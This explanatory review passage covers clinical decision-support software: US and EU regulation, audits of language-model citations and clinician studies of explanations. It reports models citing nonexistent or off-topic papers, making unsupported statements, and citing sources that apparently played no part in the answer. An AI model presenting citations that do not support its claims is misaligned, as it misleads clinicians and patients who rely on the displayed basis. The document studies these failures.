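The FDA interprets the third criterion as covering software that offers options, not software that gives a specific output or directive. Under its 2022 guidance, a program that gave only one recommendation generally counted as a device, so developers had an incentive to list several options even when only one made medical sense.

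The 2026 guidance keeps that interpretation but adds an exception. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria, FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements. Its examples show how narrow the exception is:

| FDA does not intend to enforce | FDA still oversees |
|---|---|
| Predicting a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicting the risk for the next 24 hours |
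| Suggesting one antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics | The same, with analysis of spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection |
| Recommending a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Recommending one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimating the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicting death in hospital from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |

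A modern MYCIN that suggested a single antibiotic might qualify for FDA's exception, but probably not for meningitis, which needs urgent treatment. The exception is an enforcement policy, so FDA could withdraw it without a change in the law.

The guidance doesn't specify who decides that only one option is appropriate. In practice the developer will often make that judgment first. A single suggestion, unlike a list, doesn't remind the clinician that alternatives exist, so the clinician has to rely more on the displayed basis.

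### The US certification rule

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programs. In 2021, 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians reported having certified software, according to ONC's proposed rule in the Federal Register (2025).

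In 2012, ONC first required certified software to display a citation for decision support or a source attribute, which is a fact about where a recommendation comes from, such as who developed it. In January 2024 ONC adopted a more demanding rule, which took full effect in January 2025. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) sets out attributes for evidence-based support, which includes many rule-based systems, and for predictive support, such as a model that estimates the risk of sepsis. The regulation describes both categories as additions to drug-interaction checking, so the warfarin warning seems to fall outside them.

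Predictive tools had 31 attributes. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule, explains that these attributes covered the tool's developer and funder, its intended use, its known risks, its training data, its validation and performance, and plans for maintaining it. They describe the tool in general, so a doctor could not learn from them which of the patient's results were missing or how the tool reached a particular prediction.

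ONC has withdrawn the requirement for predictive tools. It proposed the change in December 2025 as part of a deregulatory rule called HTI-5, which would have removed 34 of the program's 60 certification criteria (Reed Smith, *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*). ONC published the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), on 28 October 2026. It removes only 14 criteria, but it still drops the predictive attributes and the duty to manage the tools' risks (Pennic, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, 2026). The removal takes effect on 28 December 2026.

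The requirements for rule-based recommenders are less clear. Pennic lists the whole paragraph on displaying source attributes as eliminated, and that paragraph also covered evidence-based support. But the same article describes the change as removing "model cards" for predictive tools. Developers would need to check the amended regulation to know whether a rule must still be shown with its citation.

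ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most commenters opposed the removal. Some argued that the real readers were the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software. That is a strong objection, because a purchasing committee has more time to compare validation studies than a doctor signing an order. Low use during care also doesn't show whether the cards helped the clinicians who opened them.

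Referring safety to FDA leaves a gap because FDA doesn't review software that meets its four criteria. Nonalgorithmic points out that for many tools, only the nondiscrimination rule then remains at the federal level. Hospitals can still demand the 31 attributes in their contracts.

### The EU AI Act

The preamble to the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, excludes software that only carries out rules written by people but includes software that makes inferences from encoded knowledge. A simple if-then warning about warfarin would therefore probably fall outside the Act, while a system that reasons over a knowledge graph could fall within it.

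The main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Many AI recommenders will be high-risk because they are medical devices that an outside body must assess. Systems for emergency patient triage are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists them.

| Article | What it requires | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Enough transparency to interpret the output and use it appropriately, with instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, risks and input data | The deployer, usually the hospital |
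| 14 | A design that lets people understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias and override it | The people who oversee the system |
| 86 | A clear explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision | The person affected, on request |

Article 13 requires information that can help explain an output "where applicable". It does not require an inference path for every recommendation, and a hospital could receive full instructions without its prescribers ever seeing them.

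The EU has postponed Articles 13 and 14. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, such as emergency triage, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices.

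Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* confirms that the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026 did not change, so on its face Article 86 already applies. Its practical effect is uncertain because it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rules that classify those systems don't apply until December 2027. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A patient could eventually use Article 86 to ask about a triage decision, but not about a drug recommender that is high-risk only because it is a medical device.

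### The assumption behind the rules

The US test assumes that clinicians who can see the basis for a recommendation will not rely primarily on the recommendation. This is true only if they look at the basis and it helps them recognize bad advice. ONC's reason for removing the attributes casts doubt on whether they look, at least when the information is on a separate card. The EU's rules are more cautious, since Article 14 treats over-reliance as a risk that can remain even when users have the information.

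A developer can pass the US test without measuring what clinicians do, because the statute concerns what the software is intended to enable. FDA notes only that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the fourth criterion. Usability testing could show that doctors can find and understand the basis for a warfarin warning, but not whether they would override it when it was wrong.

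## Audits of citations: whether the source exists and supports the claim

Clinicians can't review the basis for a recommendation if the source it cites doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim. Researchers can look for these faults without involving clinicians by collecting a system's answers, looking up the cited sources and counting the failures.

### Three tests of a citation

Suppose a warning cites a source for the claim that sulfamethoxazole inhibits CYP2C9.

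| Test | Question | A source that fails | Usual check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Can anyone find the source? | A paper that nobody wrote | Look it up in a database |
| Subject | Is it about the right topic? | A real paper on knee surgery | Search the title for keywords |
| Support | Does it state or imply the claim? | A real paper on warfarin and diet | Read it and compare |

Software can check in seconds whether a cited source exists, but checking whether it supports the claim takes reading and judgment, so many audits check only existence. *Teaching Hallucination Literacy in Medical Education* lists several degrees of support, from "directly supported" to "contradicted". It treats a claim that the source doesn't address as unsupported by that source, even if the claim is plausible.

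A citation can pass all three tests and still be of little use. *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds a test of whether the source is adequate for the user's situation. For example, a study of elderly veterans may support a claim about bleeding but be a poor guide to treating a child.

Recent audits mostly concern language models, because a model writes each answer anew and may cite different sources each time. Whoever writes a rule or graph link can choose its citation once and check it before release.

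### What language models cite from memory

*The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 36 scenarios about three pairs of nerve and muscle diseases that doctors easily confuse, such as Duchenne and Becker muscular dystrophy. The models had to tell the diseases apart, describe how they progress or justify a treatment. The team then looked up every PubMed identifier in the answers. Each identifier is a number for one paper in PubMed, the US government's index of medical papers.

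Four models answered with no instruction to cite anything. Between them they gave two identifiers, both for papers in unrelated fields. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also gave 89 references by author and year, but the team could not match any of them to a specific paper. Three models then answered with an instruction to cite an identifier for every clinical claim:

| Model | Identifiers | Real paper, right field | Real paper, wrong field | No such paper |
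|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 577 | 88 (15.3%) | 455 (78.9%) | 34 (5.9%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 415 | 49 (11.8%) | 331 (79.8%) | 35 (8.4%) |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 163 | 17 (10.4%) | 135 (82.8%) | 11 (6.7%) |

More than 90% of these citations would have passed an audit that checked only whether the source exists. This is partly because PubMed numbers its records roughly in sequence, so a made-up number usually belongs to some paper. A doctor who looks up the number finds a real article and, as Ahmed and colleagues point out, may not notice that it covers a different disease.

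The 15.3% is approximate because software sorted the papers by searching for about 30 disease terms. It could have assigned a useful paper with an unusual title to the wrong field. Nobody checked whether the 88 relevant papers supported the claims attached to them. The models also worked from memory, so the result doesn't apply to products that search the literature before answering.

### HEG-TKG and its three tiers

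The same team built HEG-TKG, which takes its citations from a temporal knowledge graph, meaning one that also records when things happen. One of its links places the loss of walking in Duchenne dystrophy between the ages of 9 and 13. Language models extracted most of the links from PubMed abstracts, and the rest come from curated references such as GeneReviews. Every link has a tier:

| Tier | Rule | Confidence value | Links |
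|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | Comes from a curated reference, or matches a fact in one | 0.95 | 231 |
| Silver | Two language models extracted it, or two papers contain it | 0.85 | 629 |
| Bronze | One model extracted it from one paper | 0.70 | 5,456 |

The developers assigned the confidence values by rule, so they aren't probabilities. A silver rating can also rest on a single paper, because two models may have extracted the same link from the same abstract. Their agreement makes a copying error less likely but adds no medical evidence. The system's display nevertheless converts gold, silver and bronze into GRADE's high, moderate and low certainty, so a single case report could be rated "moderate".

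HEG-TKG retrieves the relevant links from its graph, and GPT-4.1 writes an answer from them, adding identifiers and tiers in brackets. For comparison, GPT-4.1 also answered without retrieved material and, separately, with ten short text passages from much the same sources. All three versions mentioned a similar share of the clinical features that the team expected (72% with the graph, 74% without retrieved material and 69% with text passages). All 203 identifiers cited in HEG-TKG's answers existed and counted as relevant.

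That is a clear improvement on citing from memory, but some of the paper's broader claims are too strong. Only 37% of the claims in HEG-TKG's answers carried an identifier, yet Ahmed and colleagues call every claim verifiable because the system stores the list of links behind each answer. But the prompt also instructed GPT-4.1 to add its own clinical expertise where the graph fell short, and those claims have no link to trace. In two scenarios, the team found no cited claims to audit because GPT-4.1 had reported gaps in the graph and used general knowledge instead.

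The paper also concludes that traceable answers require a graph, because the version with text passages gave no verifiable citations. But those passages were supplied without PubMed identifiers, and the prompt called only for phrases such as "per GeneReviews", so GPT-4.1 could have given an identifier only from memory. A fairer comparison would label each passage with its identifier, and that version might do as well as the graph.

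The "provenance gap" of the title is a score, and lower is better:

gap = share of expected features mentioned − (share of claims with an identifier × a reliability factor)

The team counts negative results as 0, the best possible score. HEG-TKG averaged 0.37 and the memory-only version 0.74. Because the formula starts from the features mentioned, an answer can improve its score by leaving features out. In one muscular dystrophy scenario, HEG-TKG mentioned 38% of the expected features and scored 0, while the memory-only answer mentioned 75% and scored 0.75.

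### How often the cited papers support the claims

Ahmed and colleagues then tested support, using 200 pairs of a claim and its cited paper from HEG-TKG's answers. GPT-4.1 read each paper's abstract and chose a label:

| Label | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The abstract states or implies the claim | 106 | 53% |
| The abstract does not address the specific claim | 92 | 46% |
| The abstract contradicts the claim | 2 | 1% |

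The paper's summary reports this as 99% agreement on claim support. That figure adds the first two rows, so it really means "not contradicted".

Ahmed and colleagues' audit counted some citations as relevant and uncontradicted even though one of the study's neurologists had flagged them as mistakes. For example, HEG-TKG cited a paper on myasthenia gravis of the eye muscles for a claim about the prognosis of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a different disease. The paper counted as relevant because it concerns a neuromuscular disease, and as uncontradicted because its abstract doesn't address the claim. Ahmed and colleagues compare their 1% with rates of 18–50% for invented or unsupported citations in other research, but the closest equivalent in their own audit is 47%.

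The 53% may be too low, since a full paper can contain a fact that its abstract omits. Guideline abstracts often list topics without stating any findings. This helps explain why the abstract directly supported 67% of bronze claims and 36% of silver claims, but none of the seven gold claims, which had the highest grade. Two of those seven cited the eye-muscle paper. GPT-4.1 had also written the answers it was judging, so a second judge would have made the result more convincing.

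### Ratings by neurologists and by language models

Two senior neurologists and a first-year trainee in Göttingen rated answers from HEG-TKG and from the memory-only version, without labels to show which was which. Their average scores for verifiability, on a scale of 1 to 5, were:

| Rater | Answers rated | From memory | HEG-TKG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior neurologist | 36 | 2.35 | 4.00 |
| Trainee | 72 | 3.03 | 3.69 |
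| Senior neuromuscular specialist | 11 | 2.50 | 3.80 |

All three differences are statistically significant, but ratings for safety and completeness showed no clear difference. The gain in verifiability is unsurprising, because the other version offered almost nothing to look up. The bracketed identifiers also make HEG-TKG's answers easy to recognize, so removing the labels can't have done much to blind the raters, all three of whom co-wrote the paper.

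The scores for the memory-only answers are harder to explain. On the scale, 1 meant no traceable claims and 3 meant about half of the claims were sourced, yet the trainee gave these answers an average of 3. The trainee also marked HEG-TKG down for citing facts that any specialist knows.

Three small language models also rated the answers and gave higher scores. HEG-TKG got 4.59 for verifiability and the memory-only version got 4.34. The team then had the models rate the answers again, with a report attached to each answer listing which identifiers existed and were relevant. The memory-only score fell to 1.38, while HEG-TKG's was 4.65. But the new instructions also told the models to give 1 or 2 if the report showed no identifiers and 4 or 5 if most were relevant, so the second round mostly shows that the models could follow instructions.

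The first round is more informative because these models gave high marks to text that only sounded well referenced. But it doesn't establish the paper's claim that language-model judges can't detect fabricated citations, because the answers they rated contained hardly any.

### Fifteen planted errors

To test the effect of errors in the graph, Ahmed and colleagues planted 15 false statements in HEG-TKG's evidence. GPT-4.1 still gave the correct information in 12 cases, mixed true and false in one, and repeated the error in two. One of those two answers advised against corticosteroids in Duchenne muscular dystrophy, where they are standard care. The other recommended corticosteroids as the first choice for Guillain-Barré syndrome and dismissed antibody infusions, an established treatment, as ineffective.

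The paper classifies all 15 errors as detectable because a reader could trace each statement to its source, but no doctor in the experiment tried to detect one. A traceable error can still cause harm unless someone opens the source and reads enough to notice the mismatch.

GPT-4.1 reached the 12 correct answers by overriding the evidence it was given, and it might also override a true finding that is newer than its training. When it overrides evidence, the citations beside its answer may have played no part in producing it, as with explanations composed after the answer. Alu and Oluwadare (2026), in *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, propose restricting the model to the sources it retrieves, but have not built such a system.

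### SourceCheckup and DeepRare

Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, ran the support test on a larger scale with a program called SourceCheckup. GPT-4 wrote 1,200 questions based on pages from the Mayo Clinic, the doctors' reference UpToDate and a Reddit forum. Five language models answered them and listed web pages as sources. GPT-4 then split each answer into individual statements and checked each one against every source listed in that answer. On a sample of 284 statement-source pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the majority view of three doctors 88% of the time.

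Only 40–70% of the web addresses that four models gave from memory worked. A made-up address usually leads nowhere, unlike a made-up PubMed number. A version of GPT-4 that searched the web gave addresses that worked, but about 30% of its statements had no support in any source it listed, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. These models are now old, so the method is more useful today than the percentages.

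Between about 50% and 90% of answers, depending on the model, were not fully supported. Human authors can also cite a real and relevant paper for more than it found. Ahmed and colleagues, for example, cite the 2025 journal version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, for the statement that 50–90% of answers were "unsupported", but an otherwise well-sourced answer counts as not fully supported if it contains a single unsupported statement.

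DeepRare, a 2026 system, searches for evidence online while it diagnoses rare diseases. In its developers' audit, as summarized by Ahmed and colleagues, ten physicians reviewed 180 cases and rated 95.4% of the references accurate. The failures included web addresses that didn't exist and papers about a disease that the patient didn't have. HEG-TKG scored 100% on an easier test, in which software checked only whether each source existed and was on the right subject. DeepRare ranked the correct disease first in 57% of cases, so accurate references don't guarantee a correct diagnosis.

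### Answer engines that search first

OpenEvidence answers clinical questions from curated medical sources and cites them. The company reports that over 40% of US physicians consult it daily, according to the systematic review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*. In *Reference Quality of OpenEvidence across Five Medical Specialties*, Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined all 4,979 citations OpenEvidence gave in response to 150 prompts. They confirmed no fabricated citations and found attribution errors in three abstracts, but they did not test whether the references supported the answers.

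In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 US physicians compare answers from OpenEvidence, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. The 620 main questions came from doctors who had used OpenEvidence. OpenEvidence's answers did best on all five measures, and on source quality its wins exceeded its losses by 39 percentage points.

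In the main analysis, the physicians saw the answers without the citations, so they couldn't audit the sources. They could judge only how well sourced the text seemed, much as the language models did with HEG-TKG. Raters of the same pair of answers agreed only slightly more than chance would predict on which was more verifiable (a weighted kappa of 9%, where 0% is chance and 100% is perfect agreement). OpenEvidence also sent out the surveys, and about half the raters had accounts with it. The results were similar, though, among the physicians who did see the citations.

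*Preliminary evaluation of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.3 in selected PET/CT clinical scenarios* tested two general-purpose models and found fully valid references in only 10 of 27 tasks for DeepSeek-R1 and 9 of 27 for GPT-5.3. References that nobody could find appeared in three of DeepSeek-R1's tasks and two of GPT-5.3's. More often, a reference had an outdated address or was too general, such as the title of an entire cancer staging manual. The manual exists and is on the subject, but a doctor would have to search it for the relevant passage.

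The largest recent audit covers a tool for the public, Google's AI Overviews, which are generated answers that appear above the search results. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and examined the overviews. They estimate that the cited page supported 56.7% of the cited statements they could check, after correcting for a checking program that tended to be too strict. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. When one parent asked about a child who had bumped their head, the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

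Overviews on high-risk questions were also more likely to have no citations (17.6%, compared with 6.4% for low-risk questions).

Agnoli and colleagues also scored the overviews against physicians' lists of what a good answer should and shouldn't contain. They found no relationship between accuracy and how well the cited pages supported the statements. Software did both kinds of grading, and its errors could have hidden a weak relationship. The finding is still plausible, because a true statement can have a bad citation and a poor web page can support a false one. To find out whether a recommender's advice is right, hospitals need to test the advice as well as the citations.

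### The work left to the reader

Even a good audit result leaves the reader with many citations to check. HEG-TKG's answers contain about 30 identifiers each, and OpenEvidence gave an average of 33 citations per prompt. If one of 30 citations is wrong and a doctor opens three at random, the doctor has a 10% chance of finding it. A doctor who checks the most surprising claims may do better, but would still miss an error that sounds plausible.

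Ahmed and colleagues estimate that checking a typical uncited answer by hand would take about 70 minutes, and that HEG-TKG would cut this by 50–64%. The remaining time, at least 25 minutes, is still longer than the 15-minute consultation they have in mind. They calculated these figures. Raters were instructed to look up one claim per answer and record how long it took, but the paper doesn't report those times.

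An audit also can't measure how citations affect the judgment of doctors who don't open them. Suppose two systems have the same audit score, but doctors using one open the source whenever a claim looks odd, while doctors using the other assume that somebody has already checked the references. Only the first group is likely to catch a wrong recommendation. Developers can make checking quicker by linking each statement to its supporting document, as in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*. Researchers have to study doctors directly to learn whether these links lead them to check more or simply trust more.

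## What clinicians say: surveys, interviews and ratings

When asked what they want from a recommender, clinicians have said since at least 1980 that they want explanations.

### The Stanford survey

MYCIN's developers assumed from early on that doctors would want explanations from the program. Teach and Shortliffe checked this in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* with a questionnaire that 146 physicians completed. Eighty-five of them had signed up for a course on medical computing at Stanford in August 1980. The other 61 came from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty members and affiliated local doctors, a response rate of 41%.

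The questionnaire asked which of eight uses of computers the physicians would accept, what effects they expected consultation systems to have (17 statements), and what such systems should be able to do (15 statements). Physicians marked each statement from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", which the researchers scored from −2 to +2. These are eight of the 15 statements about what a system should do:

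| A consultation system should... | Average score |
|---|---|
| Explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
| Be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| Display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| Improve the cost efficiency of tests and therapies | 0.85 |
| Simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| Never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
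| Never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| Become the standard for acceptable medical practice | −0.80 |

Explanation scored highest of the 15 statements. The course made attendees more demanding overall but did not change the relative importance of the statements.

Teach and Shortliffe didn't ask doctors to compare explanation with accuracy, so their results don't establish that doctors value explanation more. Both statements about accuracy in the questionnaire require perfection, which no human consultant offers, so a doctor could reject both and yet refuse to use a program that was wrong one time in five. Teach and Shortliffe still conclude that physicians will reject a system that gives dogmatic advice, even if its diagnoses are impressively accurate. To test that, they would have had to offer doctors a choice between an accurate program that gave no reasons and a less accurate one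 that did.

The survey also didn't define "explain", so a rule trace and a medical justification would both count as explanations. Teach and Shortliffe recommend explanations that are "understandable and persuasive", but aiming to persuade is risky when the advice is wrong.

The sample was local, and more than half of the respondents were interested enough in computers to take a course. Teach and Shortliffe see no reason to expect markedly different results nationwide, but they concede in a footnote that they can't generalize with certainty. A later account by MYCIN's developers, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, gives the number of physicians surveyed as 200, but the survey itself reports 146.

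### A German survey with three scenarios

More than 40 years later, clinicians in Germany gave a similar answer. In *AI Perceptions, Professional Identity, and AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (Moldt, Festl-Wietek and colleagues, 2026), 68 clinicians each read one of three short scenarios, assigned by the day of the month they were born. They then rated their agreement with statements about explainability, trustworthiness and responsibility on a scale of 1 to 5.

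| Scenario | Explainability | Trustworthiness | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care: the AI departs from the guideline | 4.47 | 3.11 | 4.36 |
| Emergency triage: the team disagrees with the AI and has little time | 3.92 | 3.21 | 4.16 |
| Cancer care: doctor, patient and AI decide together | 4.54 | 3.33 | 4.45 |

Clinicians tended to agree with statements that put explainability before trust, such as one about refusing to follow advice they didn't understand (averages of 3.57 to 4.00), and to disagree with statements that put trust before explainability (2.42 to 2.65).

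Explainability scored lowest in the triage scenario, at 3.92. Time pressure may be the reason, but the scenarios differed in other ways, and each had only 21 to 24 readers. The score is also a rough measure, because answers to the three explainability statements were only loosely related. Even so, 3.92 is high for a setting where clinicians may have no time to read an explanation. All 68 clinicians were taking a course on how to teach medicine, which may have made them unusually keen on explanations.

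### When clinicians want a reason

Three recent interview studies give a better idea than surveys like these of when a clinician would look at an explanation, because each team showed clinicians a prototype and had them talk through particular patients.

*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) involved seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. They looked at a tool that warns up to eight hours in advance that a patient may deteriorate and lists the three factors that contributed most to each warning. *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Wu, Vera and colleagues, 2026) involved 16 staff at one HIV clinic in South Carolina, including four physicians, three pharmacists and two social workers. They tried a display of the risk that a patient's treatment would stop controlling the virus. The smallest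 study, *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025), involved five of the nine psychologists who screen applicants for an online therapy service in Denmark. The study's prototype suggested treatment for depression, panic disorder, social phobia or a specific phobia.

Clinicians most clearly wanted an explanation when they disagreed with the software. One member of the HIV clinic's staff would open the explanation if the software rated a patient as high risk and the clinician's own estimate was lower, but probably not if the two matched. Rahman and colleagues describe senior clinicians similarly. This habit saves time, but when the clinician and the software make the same mistake, nothing prompts the clinician to open the explanation.

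Another reason was complexity, which six of the 14 intensive care clinicians mentioned. One nurse saw less need for an explanation when software assigns a bed than when it helps distinguish pneumonia from chronic lung disease.

There is less evidence about junior staff. Rahman and colleagues conclude that less experienced clinicians need explanations more, partly as a way of learning. Only two of the 14 participants raised experience as a factor, and the quotation illustrating the point comes from a senior nurse talking about junior colleagues. Only three participants had less than ten years' experience. Rahman and colleagues also conclude that explanations matter less once clinicians are used to a tool. This is plausible, but they interviewed each person only once, about a prototype, and nobody has yet checked the prediction by following users over time.

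Most of the intensive care clinicians in Rahman and colleagues' study were not troubled by explanations that contradicted each other, because they would examine the patient either way. The researchers showed them two patients, each with explanations from two methods. For one patient, the top factor from the first method matched the vital sign that had set off the alarm, while none of the factors from the second method did. Six participants said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations.

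However, the warnings for both patients were correct. A poor explanation does little damage if it leads a nurse to check on a patient who really is getting worse. The study can't show how clinicians would respond to a convincing explanation of a false alarm, or to a poor explanation that led them to dismiss a correct warning.

### What kind of reason they want

Clinicians in all these settings already had ways to judge risk, and many wanted help deciding what to do about it. One prescriber at the HIV clinic didn't need a risk score, because the patient's viral load already showed the risk, but said it would help to see how much each factor contributed. For example, if a patient had a 67% chance of treatment failure and 15 points of that came from homelessness, a social worker could try to find housing.

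That request is reasonable, but the prototype's method can't fully meet it. The HIV display used LIME, a post hoc method that estimates how much each input influenced a model's prediction for one patient. If LIME attributes 15 points of the predicted risk to homelessness, housing the patient wouldn't necessarily cut the risk by 15 points, because homelessness may partly stand in for other problems that housing would not solve. If clinicians are meant to choose treatments from such a list, the display should make this clear.

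Ten of the intensive care clinicians also wanted information they could act on, such as trends in breathing rate and blood pressure. One nurse pointed out that a long hospital stay is a well-known risk, so listing it adds little.

Chari (2024), in *An Ontology-Enabled Approach for User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems*, worked on "contextual explanations", which add information that helps a clinician interpret a prediction. Chari's system estimated the risk of chronic kidney disease in people with type 2 diabetes and answered questions about it from patient data and the American Diabetes Association's guideline. Panels of clinicians went through the system's dashboard, and their comments had four themes: actionability, the clinical value of the explanations, their connection to the patient's data, and their connection to outside medical knowledge. A list of influential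 inputs provides only the connection to the patient's data, so Chari paired the list with guideline text.

The Danish psychologists wanted to know why a factor mattered. Their display ranked the answers that counted for and against each treatment. Most of the ranking made sense to them, but it included some personal details with no obvious connection to the diagnosis. One psychologist complained that the display "doesn't tell the story why the item is important". Clancey had found the same gap in MYCIN's traces.

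The ranking was still useful when it drew attention to something a psychologist had missed. One of the four invented patients had low scores on every questionnaire, which made the case hard to judge. The model suggested treatment for a specific phobia, and its explanation highlighted a single answer in which the patient reported a phobia. Several participants were surprised because they had overlooked that answer. Clinicians can easily check this kind of reason by looking up the answer in the record.

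Clinicians also asked where the patient's data came from. The HIV display numbered a patient's visits instead of dating them, so staff couldn't tell how old a result was. One participant wondered whether an entry for injection drug use in 2022 dated from 2020, since staff don't ask about such things at every visit. The display would also need a date for each item in the patient's record, because provenance records for medical facts wouldn't answer that question.

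All five psychologists objected that the model didn't use what applicants had written in their own words. One explained that the scores can point clearly to depression while the text shows that the person is applying for the wrong treatment. An explanation based on the model's inputs can't include information the model never received, so a screener would have to know already that the text was left out or see a note about it on the screen.

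Clinicians disagreed about how much detail to show. Half of the intensive care group wanted explanations to be short and optional. At the HIV clinic, one person wanted the percentage for every factor and another had no interest in the weights. No fixed format would suit both, which supports showing a brief reason on the screen and the rest after a click.

### Ratings of graph-guided text

Researchers can show clinicians two explanations and ask which is better, instead of asking what they want. Wang, Vinh and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Graph Augmented Large Language Models for Disease Prediction*, did this with a language model that reads the diagnosis codes from one hospital visit, predicts whether a disease will be recorded at the next, and writes out its reasoning. They had trained the model on explanations built around paths from the PrimeKG knowledge graph. In 115 cases, two raters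 compared unlabelled outputs from the model with and without this training.

| Question | Preferred the graph-guided text |
|---|---|
| Which is clearer and more coherent? | 96.5% |
| Which covers the relevant factors better? | 94.8% |
| Which is more correct and sound? | 98.3% |

These percentages are probably weak evidence about the graph. The paper calls both raters clinicians, although one was a professor with a medical degree and the other a PhD student in biomedical informatics. It gives no figure for how often the two agreed, so readers can't tell whether a third rater would be likely to agree with them.

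The raters also saw what had happened to the patient. In the team's main test, the untrained model's predictions were right 47% of the time and the trained model's 84–85%. In many cases, the raters were probably comparing a right prediction with a wrong one, and knowing which was wrong would tend to make the reasoning behind it look unsound.

A fairer comparison would use a model trained in the same way on explanations written without the graph. Wang and colleagues trained such a model and found that it predicted less well, but they didn't show its explanations to the raters. The raters' preference could therefore come from the graph, from the training in general, or from better predictions.

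The source of the training explanations is another reason for caution. GPT-4o, a larger language model, wrote them from the graph paths and the true outcome, with instructions to reason as if it didn't know the outcome. The team kept only the explanations that reached the right conclusion. The smaller model therefore learned from reasoning written to fit a known result, and the raters could not check whether its explanations show how it makes predictions.

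The neurologists' ratings of HEG-TKG's verifiability also came from an uneven comparison.

### Trust scores from a simulated user

*Evidence-Based Intelligent Diagnostic and Therapeutic Visualization System with Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gain in trust, based on ratings from a language model rather than from people. The system, designed for traditional Chinese medicine, displays a graph linking a patient's symptoms to possible syndromes. In the evaluation, one language model played the patient in 30 consultations. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then scored each consultation from the patient's point of view, with and without the graph.

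The paper's summary reports a significant improvement in "diagnostic trust", with an effect size of 1.82. This kind of effect size is the average difference divided by how much the differences vary between cases, and anything above 0.8 usually counts as large. But the average over five measures rose only from 2.22 to 2.97 out of 5, and the trust score rose from 2.10 to 2.70, still below the middle of the scale. The effect size is large mainly because the model gave similar scores from one case to the next.

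Even a higher score would not be evidence about clinicians, because the scoring model had instructions to judge as a patient. Unlike a real user, it also faced no consequences if the diagnosis was wrong. Its scores were predictions of how a person might fill in a questionnaire, and the study contains no human answers to compare them with.

Scoring 30 cases with one model shows how consistently that model rates one version higher, but it doesn't capture how doctors differ in experience, workload and opinion of computers. Simulating more cases would make the average more precise but no more relevant to doctors.

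In another part of the evaluation, the model simulated a user and rated how easy it would be to find acupuncture points on the body from either plain text or a plan with a rotatable 3D figure. The plan with the figure scored 3.50 and the text 1.63. But the model received only a description of the figure, so unlike a real user, it never had to rotate the figure or find the points.

It's also unclear whether more trust would be desirable, since the program's first choice of syndrome was correct 47% of the time in a separate test on more than 2,000 medical records. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they still need a controlled study with practitioners. A simulated user may be an easy way to catch confusing wording before such a study, but it can't replace one.

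### What stated preferences can show

Interviews are a good way to find out which words clinicians understand. Kelly and colleagues defined "confidence" as the probability of a prediction and "uncertainty" as how widely that probability might vary. The psychologists they interviewed soon mixed up the two terms, but they read the chart correctly, and one said a wide shape on it meant the model was "unsure". A developer could learn from a few such interviews to keep the chart and change the labels.

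Interviews also reveal objections that would stop people from using a system. The psychologists could accept software that sent clear cases straight to an interview, but one objected strongly to letting it turn anyone away. They also wanted assurance that it would consider suicide risk. At the HIV clinic, one prescriber thought companies were releasing AI too quickly and wanted to run it alongside normal practice before relying on it. Interviews with five or 16 people can identify such objections, but the samples are too small to estimate how common they are.

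It is harder to predict what clinicians will do from what they say. The HIV clinic's staff saw three prepared examples, in which the risk levels on the screen were not predicted from the patient data beside them. The staff had no track record to judge, so their average trust score of nearly 4 out of 5 reflects their impression of the design.

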